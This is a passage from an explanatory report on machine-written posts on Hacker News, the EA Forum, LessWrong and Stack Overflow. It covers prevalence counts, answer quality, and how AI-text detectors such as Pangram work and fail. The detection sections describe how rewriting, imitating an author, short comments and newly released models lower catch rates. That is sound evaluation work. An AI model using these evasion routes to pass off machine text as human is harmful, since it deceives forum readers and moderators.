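The moderators haven't given a percentage. In a discussion later in 2026, dang wrote that when the moderators check the data, it doesn't support most accusations about bots and paid promotion. He considers an accusation almost certainly wrong if the account was posting about, say, the programming language Erlang in 2019. Old posts are reasonable evidence that an account isn't fake, but they don't show whether its owner now pastes in replies from a chatbot. Another user had seen incoherent posts from old accounts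 and suspected that hackers had taken over the accounts or that their owners had connected them to bots.

Zalewski and Marginalia both collected their data in February 2026, the month before Hacker News added its ban on generated comments to its guidelines. Their figures could serve as a baseline for measuring the rule's effect if someone repeated the counts with the same methods.

### The EA Forum and LessWrong

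The EA Forum reader who complained in September 2026 about exhausting lists of new posts also counted 14 posts in one day. The reader identified some of them as AI-generated, and another user later defended at least three of those, so the reader had identified at least 21% of the day's posts as AI-generated. A few others came from accounts one day old, and the reader couldn't tell at a glance whether they were worth reading or exactly how much a model had contributed. The reader said every day had been like this lately.

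There are so few posts that reclassifying one changes the share by seven percentage points. The reader also chose the day while making a complaint, so it was probably worse than a typical day. Still, the reader didn't object to using AI to tidy up prose, so the posts in question weren't borderline cases.

The count covers every post the forum published that day, including posts with a single vote that few people would open. The front page favours posts with more karma, so a reader who looks only there should see fewer machine-written posts. People who read every new post to find promising newcomers will see the most, and the forum depends on them to give those newcomers their first votes.

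LessWrong rejects many machine-written posts before publication, so a count of its published posts would miss them. The best available figures come from the commenter who wanted looser rules for automated alignment research. They show about two manual rejections a month for AI writing, compared with 507 posts accepted in February 2026. The commenter concluded that these rejections came to under 1% of posts.

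The arithmetic is right, but the figure leaves out the much larger number of automatic rejections, for which the commenter gave no total, so it isn't the machine-written share of submissions. If software had rejected 100 machine-written posts in February, they would have made up about a sixth of the total when added to the accepted posts. If it had rejected 500, they would have made up about half. A moderator replied by pointing to the list of rejected posts and asking whether the site would be better if it let in unmarked AI text. That suggests the number of rejections was large, but the moderator didn't give it.

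The 507 accepted posts almost certainly also included some unmarked machine-written ones, because the rules for established users were still loosely enforced in February. Nobody has said how many there were.

### Counts that nobody has published

The moderators of LessWrong and the EA Forum could answer much of this. Pangram has scanned every new EA Forum post since July 2026, so the moderators there could publish how many posts fell in each of the four label bands and how many views each band received. LessWrong could publish monthly totals for submissions, automatic rejections and accepted posts. Neither site has released such totals, so outsiders have had to rely on one reader's tally and a search through a list of rejections.

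Hacker News would be harder to measure, but not very expensive. One user estimated that Pangram would charge between $200 and $2,000 to check 2,000 linked articles a month, at 2,000 words each. beekthos added this to a to-do list after several people asked for it, but was wary of publicly accusing authors. For comments, a researcher could run a detector on random samples from new and established accounts. The site's "showdead" setting displays killed comments, which would allow a separate estimate for some of what moderation removes. But many comments are too short to test. Pangram excluded everything under 50 words from its own study, and the same cutoff would exclude a typical one-line reply.

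A new scan with Pangram would also share any weaknesses of the existing ones. Zalewski used Pangram, as do the EA Forum and LessWrong, and Pangram collected the Reddit browsing data itself. Pew Research Center used the free version and chose its threshold so that the results would closely match those of Pangram 3.3. If the detector tends to miss text from a particular model, or text that an author has reworked, all of these figures will be too low, and their agreement would not show that they are accurate. La Cava and colleagues used a different detector, but their data end in 2024.

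None of the measurements covers Stack Overflow. Its ban on machine-written answers makes them harder to count, because moderators delete the ones they find and people who post them have a reason to disguise them. A count of the remaining answers would include only those the moderators missed, so working out the total posted would also require the number deleted.

No one has separated posts by AI agents from posts by people who paste in a model's text, either, and a detector can give both kinds the same score. The EA Forum reader suspected that bots were finding the site, registering and posting on their own. If that happens often, making it harder to open an account would remove many of the posts. It would do little to stop a regular user who has Claude write up an idea after a 60-hour working week.

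## Are machine-written posts worse?

In the earlier example of a crowded forum, half of the human posts were good but only one in twenty of the machine-written ones. Those figures were illustrative, and real ones are hard to find because "good" can mean several things. A post can be correct, meaning that nothing in it is false. It can contain a lot of new material for its length. It can be useful, meaning that the person who asked ends up with working code. And readers can approve of it by voting it up or accepting it as the answer.

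A post can be accurate and have a tidy layout that readers like, yet not solve the problem. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a programmer who asked why a web page wasn't showing its file-upload area. ChatGPT explained how to set a file path and find the file on the computer. Every sentence of such an answer could be true, but the upload area would still be missing. The human answer on Stack Overflow told the programmer to add an identifier to the code.

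### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

Kabir and colleagues chose 517 Stack Overflow questions, some popular and some obscure, from before and after ChatGPT's release. They pasted each one into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers marked the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials as a guide. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77%. The most common fault, in 54% of the incorrect answers, was a misunderstanding of the question. Only 28% of the incorrect answers had faulty code.

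Any answer with at least one false statement counted toward the 52% marked incorrect, even if the rest of it solved the problem. Kabir and colleagues gave no error rate for the human answers, so the figure doesn't show how much worse ChatGPT was than a typical person on the site. An accepted answer is also a high standard for comparison, because the asker chose it.

ChatGPT's answers were fully correct for 55% of popular questions and 42% of obscure ones. They were correct for 53% of questions from before its release and 42% of later ones. Kabir and colleagues attribute these differences to how much ChatGPT's training data contained on each subject. If so, ChatGPT was least reliable on new and obscure problems, which are the ones programmers most need a forum for.

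Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers gave both the same formatting and didn't reveal which was which. Each participant had 20 minutes and could run the code or search the web, but not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time.

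The 77% is less alarming than it sounds. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so picking among its answers at random would have given a wrong one about 63% of the time. The missed errors are more worrying, since the participants had time, tools and instructions to check, and most forum readers have less of all three. Seven of the twelve participants blamed ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations for the errors they missed. The study was small, so its percentages are rough. Participants also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so some of their preference for human answers may have been prejudice.

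### Newer models

Kabir and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and it answered six correctly. At that rate, the share of incorrect answers would fall from 52% to about 37%, assuming GPT-4 made no mistakes on the questions GPT-3.5 got right.

Models have improved a lot since then. *PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 of them on 99 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise, in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved all the easy and medium exercises, and 99% and 97% of the hard ones, respectively. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, solved 73% of the hard ones. But LeetCode exercises state the whole problem precisely, while people on forums often leave out important details. So a model that scores well may still misunderstand forum questions, which was GPT-3.5's most common fault.

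There is less evidence on real questions, and most of it concerns older models. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on questions from Stack Overflow, and used the same two models to mark the answers. GPT-4o gave Claude's answers an average of 7.21, while Claude gave them 5.88. Because the two models differed this much over the same answers, their marks are a poor guide to how many were right.

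Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, examined code from real conversations between April 2023 and July 2025. In conversations that stayed on one Python task for at least five replies, undefined variables appeared in 23.5% of first replies and 32.8% of fifth replies, so asking again evidently didn't guarantee better code. But people tend to keep asking when something has gone wrong, so hard cases are probably overrepresented in these conversations. The study also had no human-written code for comparison.

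The 52% figure is still relevant to machine-written answers from early 2023 that remain in Stack Overflow's archive. The share of wrong answers from a good 2026 model is probably much lower, but none of these studies repeated the 2023 test with a current model, and people who post on forums don't always use the best one.

### Correct but hard to read

As models make fewer mistakes, the other senses of quality matter more. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. The proof came with a computer-checked version. On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant,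 and she needed a model to gather the main claims, which were scattered through the text.

Moshkovitz spent weeks on the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, then prepared a two-hour talk to give other researchers her "mental map" of it. The paper was correct and contained a completely new construction, but even specialists could do little with it until somebody explained it. The posts that annoy the EA Forum's moderators are easy to read but contain almost nothing, so a reader who judged by the prose would prefer them to the paper.

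### The same text with different labels

Approval is an imperfect measure of quality even when people wrote everything. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), independent judges read pairs of answers without any information about who wrote them. Their choice matched Stack Overflow's 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Someone who gives machine-written text a low rating may dislike the text itself or the fact that a model wrote it. Much of the research compares different human and AI works, as *Know Your Author* (2026) points out, so it can't separate these two reasons. The solution is to show people the same text and change only the label.

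Experiments often find that people rate work lower when they are told that AI made it or helped to make it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several. Readers rated news articles more favourably when told that a person had written them, and 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made. In another 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. The summary also reports that this loss of trust appears when people believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI text, as they are on most forums. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers rated essays and stories lower after learning that a model had helped, especially if it had generated content. They also disagreed more about the same piece.

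Some of this penalty is reasonable. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that disclosure had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems. We would expect this from the argument from testimony, since a poem about grief loses something if nobody grieved.

The penalty may also fade as people get used to AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. Each piece came with a note on the author's rank and whether the author had used AI, and the researchers varied both at random. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but a junior title lowered both.

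Nearly 98% of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. The Microsoft result is limited because the researchers couldn't tell how many engineers had noticed the note, and because the note described a person using a tool, which readers may mind less than a post written entirely by a model.

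In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of code reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, and only 10.9% trusted them more. Some reviewers' distrust may come from experience with bad AI-written code rather than prejudice. But *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites studies in which people rated AI text at least as highly as human text, particularly when they valued accuracy and efficiency. None of the label experiments used forum posts, so it is unclear how much of the hostility on Hacker News or LessWrong is a reaction to the label alone.

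### What moderators have seen

Moderators see more bad posts than other users do because they read submissions that nobody else sees. Under LessWrong's 2025 policy, one moderator reported four or five machine-written submissions a day and described them as "very evidently much worse" than the rest. Raymond Arnold thought some were about as good as the bottom quarter of the site's content, but he considered that quarter below the standard the moderators wanted. The EA Forum's moderators had seen "a lot" of the padded posts mentioned earlier.

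Authors can misjudge their own posts too, including the high-karma users whose judgement LessWrong's moderators had come to doubt. The user who had dictated two-thirds of a series to Claude later explained that the transcripts had seemed good enough at first because the user would have understood them three months earlier. The user realised only later that hardly anyone else would be able to follow them.

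These impressions come from experienced readers and are worth taking seriously. But the moderators didn't publish ratings or compare random samples, and they were usually judging text that they already knew or suspected a model had written. They also couldn't count the good machine-written posts that they mistook for human ones, a problem that a Hacker News user raised about AI-edited comments. One LessWrong user had never noticed writing that relied heavily on a model "done well", but may have missed the good examples for the same reason.

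Some posts written with a model's help have done well, including several by Neel Nanda and one by Buck that LessWrong curated. Jan Kulveit credited Claude with writing his post *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*. One reader considered it a success and guessed that Kulveit had edited the text little because he had already put so much into the conversation that produced it. These posts show that a model's help needn't ruin a post, but not how often such help works, since people remember the successes and these writers were already good researchers.

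### Who submits the posts

One explanation for both the complaints and the successes is that good authors check what a model gives them and discard much of it, while other people post whatever it produces. If so, the poor posts on a forum may reflect the people who submit them more than what models can do.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that machine-written answers on Stack Overflow are worse. They compared people who had mostly asked questions with people who had mostly answered them, using data from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the people who had mostly asked questions posted more answers each, and their answers became more like the ones GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. The share of their answers that questioners accepted fell immediately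 by two percentage points and then kept falling. The established answerers' text barely changed, and their acceptance rate initially rose by about two points.

Both groups could use the same chatbot, but those with less experience of answering seem to have relied on it more. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the askers' success fell because of harder questions or more competition. But they could only infer who had used ChatGPT, and the experienced answerers may simply have obeyed the site's ban. People asking questions may also have started to prefer familiar names, as the Microsoft engineers favoured senior authors.

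At the other extreme, a model can produce work that almost no forum user could match. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades, but earlier methods were either very slightly slower or relied on random choices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically 6.2 Astra. They checked the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

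A year earlier, an expert had to do more of the work. Willison (2025) quoted Aaronson's account of working with GPT-5 on a problem in quantum computing. Its first attempts were wrong, but after Aaronson explained why over several rounds, it gave him something better. He thought it could help "if you otherwise know what you're doing". By late 2026 a model could supply the main ideas itself, but Khanna, Putterman and Song still had the expertise to tell that the ideas were right and to make them readable.

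Even a very strong model looks good partly because somebody filters its output. Aaronson reported that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open mathematical problems before the October release and published 372 results. If someone had posted every attempt to a forum, about nine in ten would have been failures. One of the published results, on the Hodge conjecture, also had to be withdrawn because of a sign error.

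Knowing that an expert could have done better with the same model does little to help a moderator with fifty bad submissions. But the explanation suggests that newer models will make unchecked posts more accurate, even if their authors are no more careful. Newer models will help less with a post that starts from two bullet points, unless its author asks the model for better ideas instead of more paragraphs.

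## Can machine-written posts be reliably detected?

LessWrong rejects some posts because of a detector's score, and the EA Forum uses detector scores to choose its labels. Both practices rely on software being able to tell a model's wording from a person's. It usually can now for long English prose, and the best detectors very rarely flag human writing. They do much worse on short comments, code, and text that a person and a model wrote together, which make up a large part of what people post on forums.

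Most detectors score a text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of machine-written texts that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold, as LessWrong did, reduces misses but increases false positives, sometimes greatly. In *Who Writes What* (2025), the open-source tool GLTR flagged 0.05% of human texts at a threshold of 0.95 and 99.3% at a threshold of 0.5.

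### How detectors work

A detector can work even when machine-written text seems ordinary. As lcamtuf explained alongside his count of Hacker News stories, a model asked for the same essay twice writes in a similar style both times. Many people share each of the model's habits, but hardly anyone has all of them.

One method measures how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run one over a finished post and see how likely it found the words the author chose. The usual summary is *perplexity*. If the model gave the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

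perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the text's perplexity is 10. Models favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much this unpredictability varies from one part of the text to another.

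Detectors that measure how predictable a text is can mistake predictable human writing for machine writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which models have seen in training. Someone writing in a second language with a small vocabulary may also choose predictable words. Whoever runs the detector also has to guess which model to measure with, because they don't know which one wrote the post.

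Emi and Spero's company, Pangram, trains a *classifier* instead, a neural network that learns from examples of human and machine-written text. Its training works as follows:

1. The company collects a pool of about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier.
2. For some of them, it has a language model write a "mirror", a text that closely matches the original's content. The network then can't succeed just by learning which subjects people write about.
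3. The network trains on these pairs until it can tell most of them apart.
4. The company runs it over the rest of the pool, picks out the human texts that it wrongly flags, has a model write mirrors of those, and trains the network again on the larger set.

Most documents are so easy to classify that further training on them doesn't improve the network, so the last training step focuses on the documents it misclassified. A classifier can still do poorly on kinds of writing that weren't in its training data. When Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data, an early version of Pangram wrongly flagged as machine-written 0.8% of the emails that staff at the energy company Enron had written years before. After they trained it on most of those emails, it made no mistakes on 1,000 they had held back.

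A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's text. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word text would contain about 100 of them by chance, give or take about 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly came from the model. But watermarking needs the cooperation of the company that provides the model, as Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) point out in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. A forum would need every company to cooperate, and people can remove the watermarking step from a model they run on their own computers.

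A moderator can also give a post to a general-purpose model and ask who wrote it. This worked badly until recently. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 72 models this way in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% accuracy on who had worded a text, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one human text in 9,687. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, and Pangram cost $376.

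Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify who had come up with a text's ideas. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 98% of the stories, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. A model's ideas can therefore be detectable even when a person writes the text, which matters for LessWrong and the EA Forum because their rules cover only wording. But a model's ideas may be easier to detect in a plot than in an argument about AI safety.

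### Pangram's error rates

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human-written text in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. These are Pangram's own figures, and independent tests are a better guide because a company can choose texts that suit its product.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI took its human passages from 99 established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) checked ordinary web pages old enough to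 serve as human-written controls. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, combined 24 public collections.

| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | Machine-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 version | 0 of 1,992 | 1–3% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 with a plain prompt, 30 of 297 imitating an author |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model |
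| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

Finding no false positives in 495 texts does not rule out a false positive rate as high as 0.6%, because a detector with that rate would produce the same result about one time in twenty. The larger samples are stronger evidence and suggest a rate of around 0.01% for this kind of text. Outside testing has therefore broadly confirmed that Pangram rarely flags human writing.

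Tests haven't confirmed the very low miss rate reported for Pangram. In Epoch AI's test, it caught nearly all the fiction in which a model imitated a particular author, but missed a quarter of the scientific writing. People may have a model imitate their own writing for innocent reasons. Neel Nanda gives Gemini his earlier writing to imitate, which may be one reason LessWrong's detector scored his posts at zero.

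### A detector for Stack Overflow

GPTZero correctly classified only 80% of a test set of Stack Overflow answers, which are often short and full of code. In *SOGPTSpotter*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector for the site. They began with 6,000 accepted answers from before ChatGPT's release, each with more than five upvotes and an author with a reputation above 1,000. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write two more answers to each question. They wanted the first, the "reference answer", to be as formal, thorough and wordy as a stereotypical chatbot's. For the second, they varied the length and tone to resemble what people might really post.

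SOGPTSpotter uses BigBird, a neural network designed for long texts, to turn each answer into a list of numbers. It then measures the distance *D* between two answers, which is 0 if their lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Training reduces the quantity

max(0, *D*(reference, ChatGPT) − *D*(reference, human) + 0.6)

which reaches zero once the human answer is at least 0.6 further from the reference than the ChatGPT answer is. To check a new post, the detector has a model write a reference answer to the same question and measures how close the post is to it.

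Ma and colleagues tested SOGPTSpotter on 600 held-back questions, and it classified 97.67% of the answers correctly. Their other figures imply that it caught 580 of the 600 ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8 of the 600 human ones, a false-positive rate of 1.3%. DetectGPT, which measures predictability as GPTZero does, did about as badly. But RoBERTa, a standard network, reached 95.87% once the researchers had trained it on the same answers as SOGPTSpotter. Most of the gain over GPTZero therefore came from training on Stack Overflow answers. Comparing each answer with a reference answer added less than two percentage points.

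The researchers then ran SOGPTSpotter on 50,000 answers posted between November 2022 and April 2024. It flagged 146. For 50 of these, the researchers submitted an edit that replaced the answer with a note calling it AI-generated. Reviewers on the site accepted 47 of the edits, and those answers came down. Two of the three answers that stayed up were under 30 tokens long, and the third was mostly code.

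This is encouraging, but the reviewers read the accusation before they judged the answer, so their agreement doesn't prove that a model wrote it. The detector also raised surprisingly few flags. At a false-positive rate of 1.3%, 50,000 human answers would produce about 670 false flags, several times the total it raised. It evidently behaved differently on real answers than in the laboratory, and may have missed far more of the machine-written ones. Nobody checked the answers it didn't flag, so 146 in 50,000 isn't a usable estimate of how many were machine-written.

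### People as detectors

Russell and colleagues paid nine people to read articles of under 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by models. The four readers who seldom or never wrote with a model caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. That is little better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. They tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone. Anyone who accuses a stranger of posting "AI slop" on Hacker News for those reasons could easily be wrong.

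The five readers who often used models for writing did far better on the same articles, catching 93% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagging 3% of the human-written ones. The five then read another 240 articles, including some from newer models. Across all 300, their majority vote was wrong only once.

Individually, the readers were less reliable. One caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, which came out during the study. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in one batch. A moderator reviewing posts alone is in the same position as one of these readers. To get the reliability of five, a forum would have to pay five readers, which at the study's rate of $2 an article would cost $150 a day for the 15 new posts that one EA Forum user complained about.

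### How many flags are wrong

To judge how far to trust a detector's flags, a forum needs to know the detector's error rates and have some idea of the *base rate*, the share of all posts that are machine-written. Suppose models wrote 100 of a forum's 1,000 posts. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written posts and has a false-positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 9 of the 900 human posts, so about 9% of its flags would be mistakes.

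If models wrote only 10 of the 1,000 posts, the same detector correctly flags 9 or 10 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 human ones. Just over half of its flags are now mistakes, although the detector is no worse than before. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of machine-written posts that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

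(1 − *b*)*f* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A much lower false-positive rate nearly removes the problem:

| False-positive rate | Wrong flags if models wrote 100 of 1,000 posts | Wrong flags if models wrote 10 of 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Pangram's false positive rate in the large tests was roughly 0.01%. At that rate, half its flags would be wrong only if models wrote about one post in 10,000. All the forums in this debate probably have a much higher share of machine-written posts.

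Missed posts make a detector's flags less reliable, but much less so than false positives do. If the detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% caught only half of the 10 machine-written posts, about 2% of its flags would be wrong instead of 1%. But readers would have little reason to trust that a person wrote an unflagged post. Suppose models wrote 100 of the 1,000 posts and the detector missed 80% of them, as Pangram did with one model's abstracts. About 8% of the unflagged posts would then be machine-written, compared with 10% of all the posts.

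### Hard cases

Short comments give a detector little text to analyze. *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count*, by Masrour, explains that Pangram won't judge fewer than 50 words because the company found that it needs more context. When Jabarian and Imas tested texts below that length, the false-positive rate rose to 2.5% for restaurant reviews, though they had few examples. At that rate, if models wrote 10 of 1,000 comments, nearly three quarters of the flags would be wrong.

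Formulaic writing also makes detectors less reliable. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pangram 3.3* that false positives are more likely for bullet lists, instructions, templated text and dense mathematics. A good Stack Overflow answer made up of numbered steps and a block of code could therefore be wrongly flagged. Detectors also miss machine-written posts more often when they are mathematical. In *SnapJudge* (2026), simple classifiers with a false-positive rate of 0.1% caught at most 31% of the proofs that leading models had written.

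When a person and a model both contribute to a text, people may disagree about what counts as a detection error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged no abstracts in a sample from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after a model lightly edited them. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80% of the edited versions. Such a flag would be correct on Hacker News, which forbids AI-edited comments, but wrong on LessWrong, which allows light edits by a model. Rewriting a machine-written text, on the other hand, can sharply reduce the chance that a detector catches it.

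A verdict that a text is partly machine-written is weaker evidence than a verdict that a model wrote all of it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false-positive rates when only "AI" verdicts were counted, but Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts were included too. The EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label therefore probably deserves less trust than its label for entirely machine-written posts.

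Detectors once had a bad record with people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested several on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and found a consistent bias against these writers. Emi and Spero report that GPTZero still flagged 7.7% of the essays as machine-written after an update that October. Their own detector flagged none of the 91, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities.

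These results suggest that the bias of 2023 isn't inevitable, but they come from the company that sells the detector. Masrour and colleagues also list fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so the previous version evidently still produced some. They report a false-positive rate of 0.17% for human academic writing put through Google Translate, compared with 0.02% for academic writing in English, but the 0.17% represents a single error in 600 texts. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations from what the detector is meant to judge. A flag on such a translation could be right about the English wording but misleading about whose ideas the text contains.

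Detectors can suddenly miss much more machine-written text when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's older models and then tested them on the next one. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewritten abstracts for 18 of 20 models, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Commercial detectors have the same problem. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human shortly after the model's release, and did much better after an update.

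Training on every model doesn't make detection fully reliable. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model. Together, the detectors caught nearly all the machine-written abstracts but wrongly flagged 12% of human ones. A single detector they trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's.

Tests on old writing also can't measure how often detectors flag people who have picked up models' phrasing. Researchers use texts from before ChatGPT because they can be sure that no model wrote them, but the people who wrote them hadn't spent their working days reading model output. Bestvater and colleagues found that constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled on the web between 2023 and 2026, and as with em dashes, human writing may account for part of the increase. Desai and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Carbon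 on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, and it flagged 0.5% of them. Nobody knows whether these were false positives or machine-written articles that Pangram had missed. Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum talk to models more than most people do, so false-positive rates measured on old texts may be too low for them.

### What a flag can justify

Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding how many false positives are acceptable for a particular use, then setting the threshold to stay below that limit. A forum that follows this advice needs a different limit for each way it uses a flag.

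A review queue can tolerate the most mistakes, because a person looks at each flagged post before anything happens to its author. Even with a false-positive rate of 1% and only 10 machine-written posts in 1,000, a moderator would have about 20 posts to check instead of 1,000. But a moderator who already knows the score may simply agree with it, and would learn more by asking the author for an earlier draft or for an explanation of the argument.

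Pangram's error rates are also good enough for a public label on long English posts, if authors can dispute it. The label should describe the wording and not accuse anyone of breaking a rule. Posts that are mostly code and short comments are better left unlabeled.

Automatic rejection needs a false-positive rate well below 1%. LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026. If people had written all of them, a 1% rate would mean about five wrongful rejections a month, and a 0.01% rate would mean about one every 20 months. LessWrong's actual rate is probably higher than in Pangram's best results, since the moderators lowered their threshold. In Jabarian and Imas's test, lowering Pangram's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the false-positive rate from zero to 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongful rejection every two months at LessWrong. That may be acceptable if a moderator quickly reads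 every appeal, but the forum would need to recheck the rate whenever Pangram releases a new version.

A detector's score can't justify banning a user, even after several flags. With a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who writes 200 posts without a model has an 87% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. At 0.01%, the chance is 2%. But the errors probably aren't independent. A person whose natural style resembles a model's will write that way in every post, so several flags on one account could all have the same mistaken basis. Moderators have better grounds for a ban if the account publishes long posts faster than anyone could type them, or if its owner can't explain what the posts mean.

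## Does banning machine-written text help? The evidence from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow banned machine-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release. In 2023, the company that runs the site clashed with its volunteer moderators over how sure a moderator must be before suspending someone for posting such answers. Researchers have since tried to measure how this ban and similar ones affected the number and quality of posts.

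### The ban of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 6 December, Stack Overflow had temporarily banned users from posting its answers because too few were correct, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI’s ChatGPT chatbot* (2022). This was a fair judgement at the time, since Kabir and colleagues later found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Hacker News later banned generated comments because its threads are for conversation between people. Unlike Stack Overflow's reason, this one still holds if models become accurate.

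Stack Overflow is the largest of nearly 180 sites in the Stack Exchange network, which covers subjects from Linux to English usage. The company soon let each site set its own rule, and 18 had banned machine-written text by April 2023. Moderators on these sites read suspicious posts, sometimes ran a detector, deleted what they judged to be machine-written and suspended some of the users who had posted it. Stack Overflow's moderators dealt with thousands of such posts, while those on the Unix & Linux site removed only a few.

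Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Long-term contributors complained about newcomers who, to earn reputation quickly, pasted in answers with little checking.

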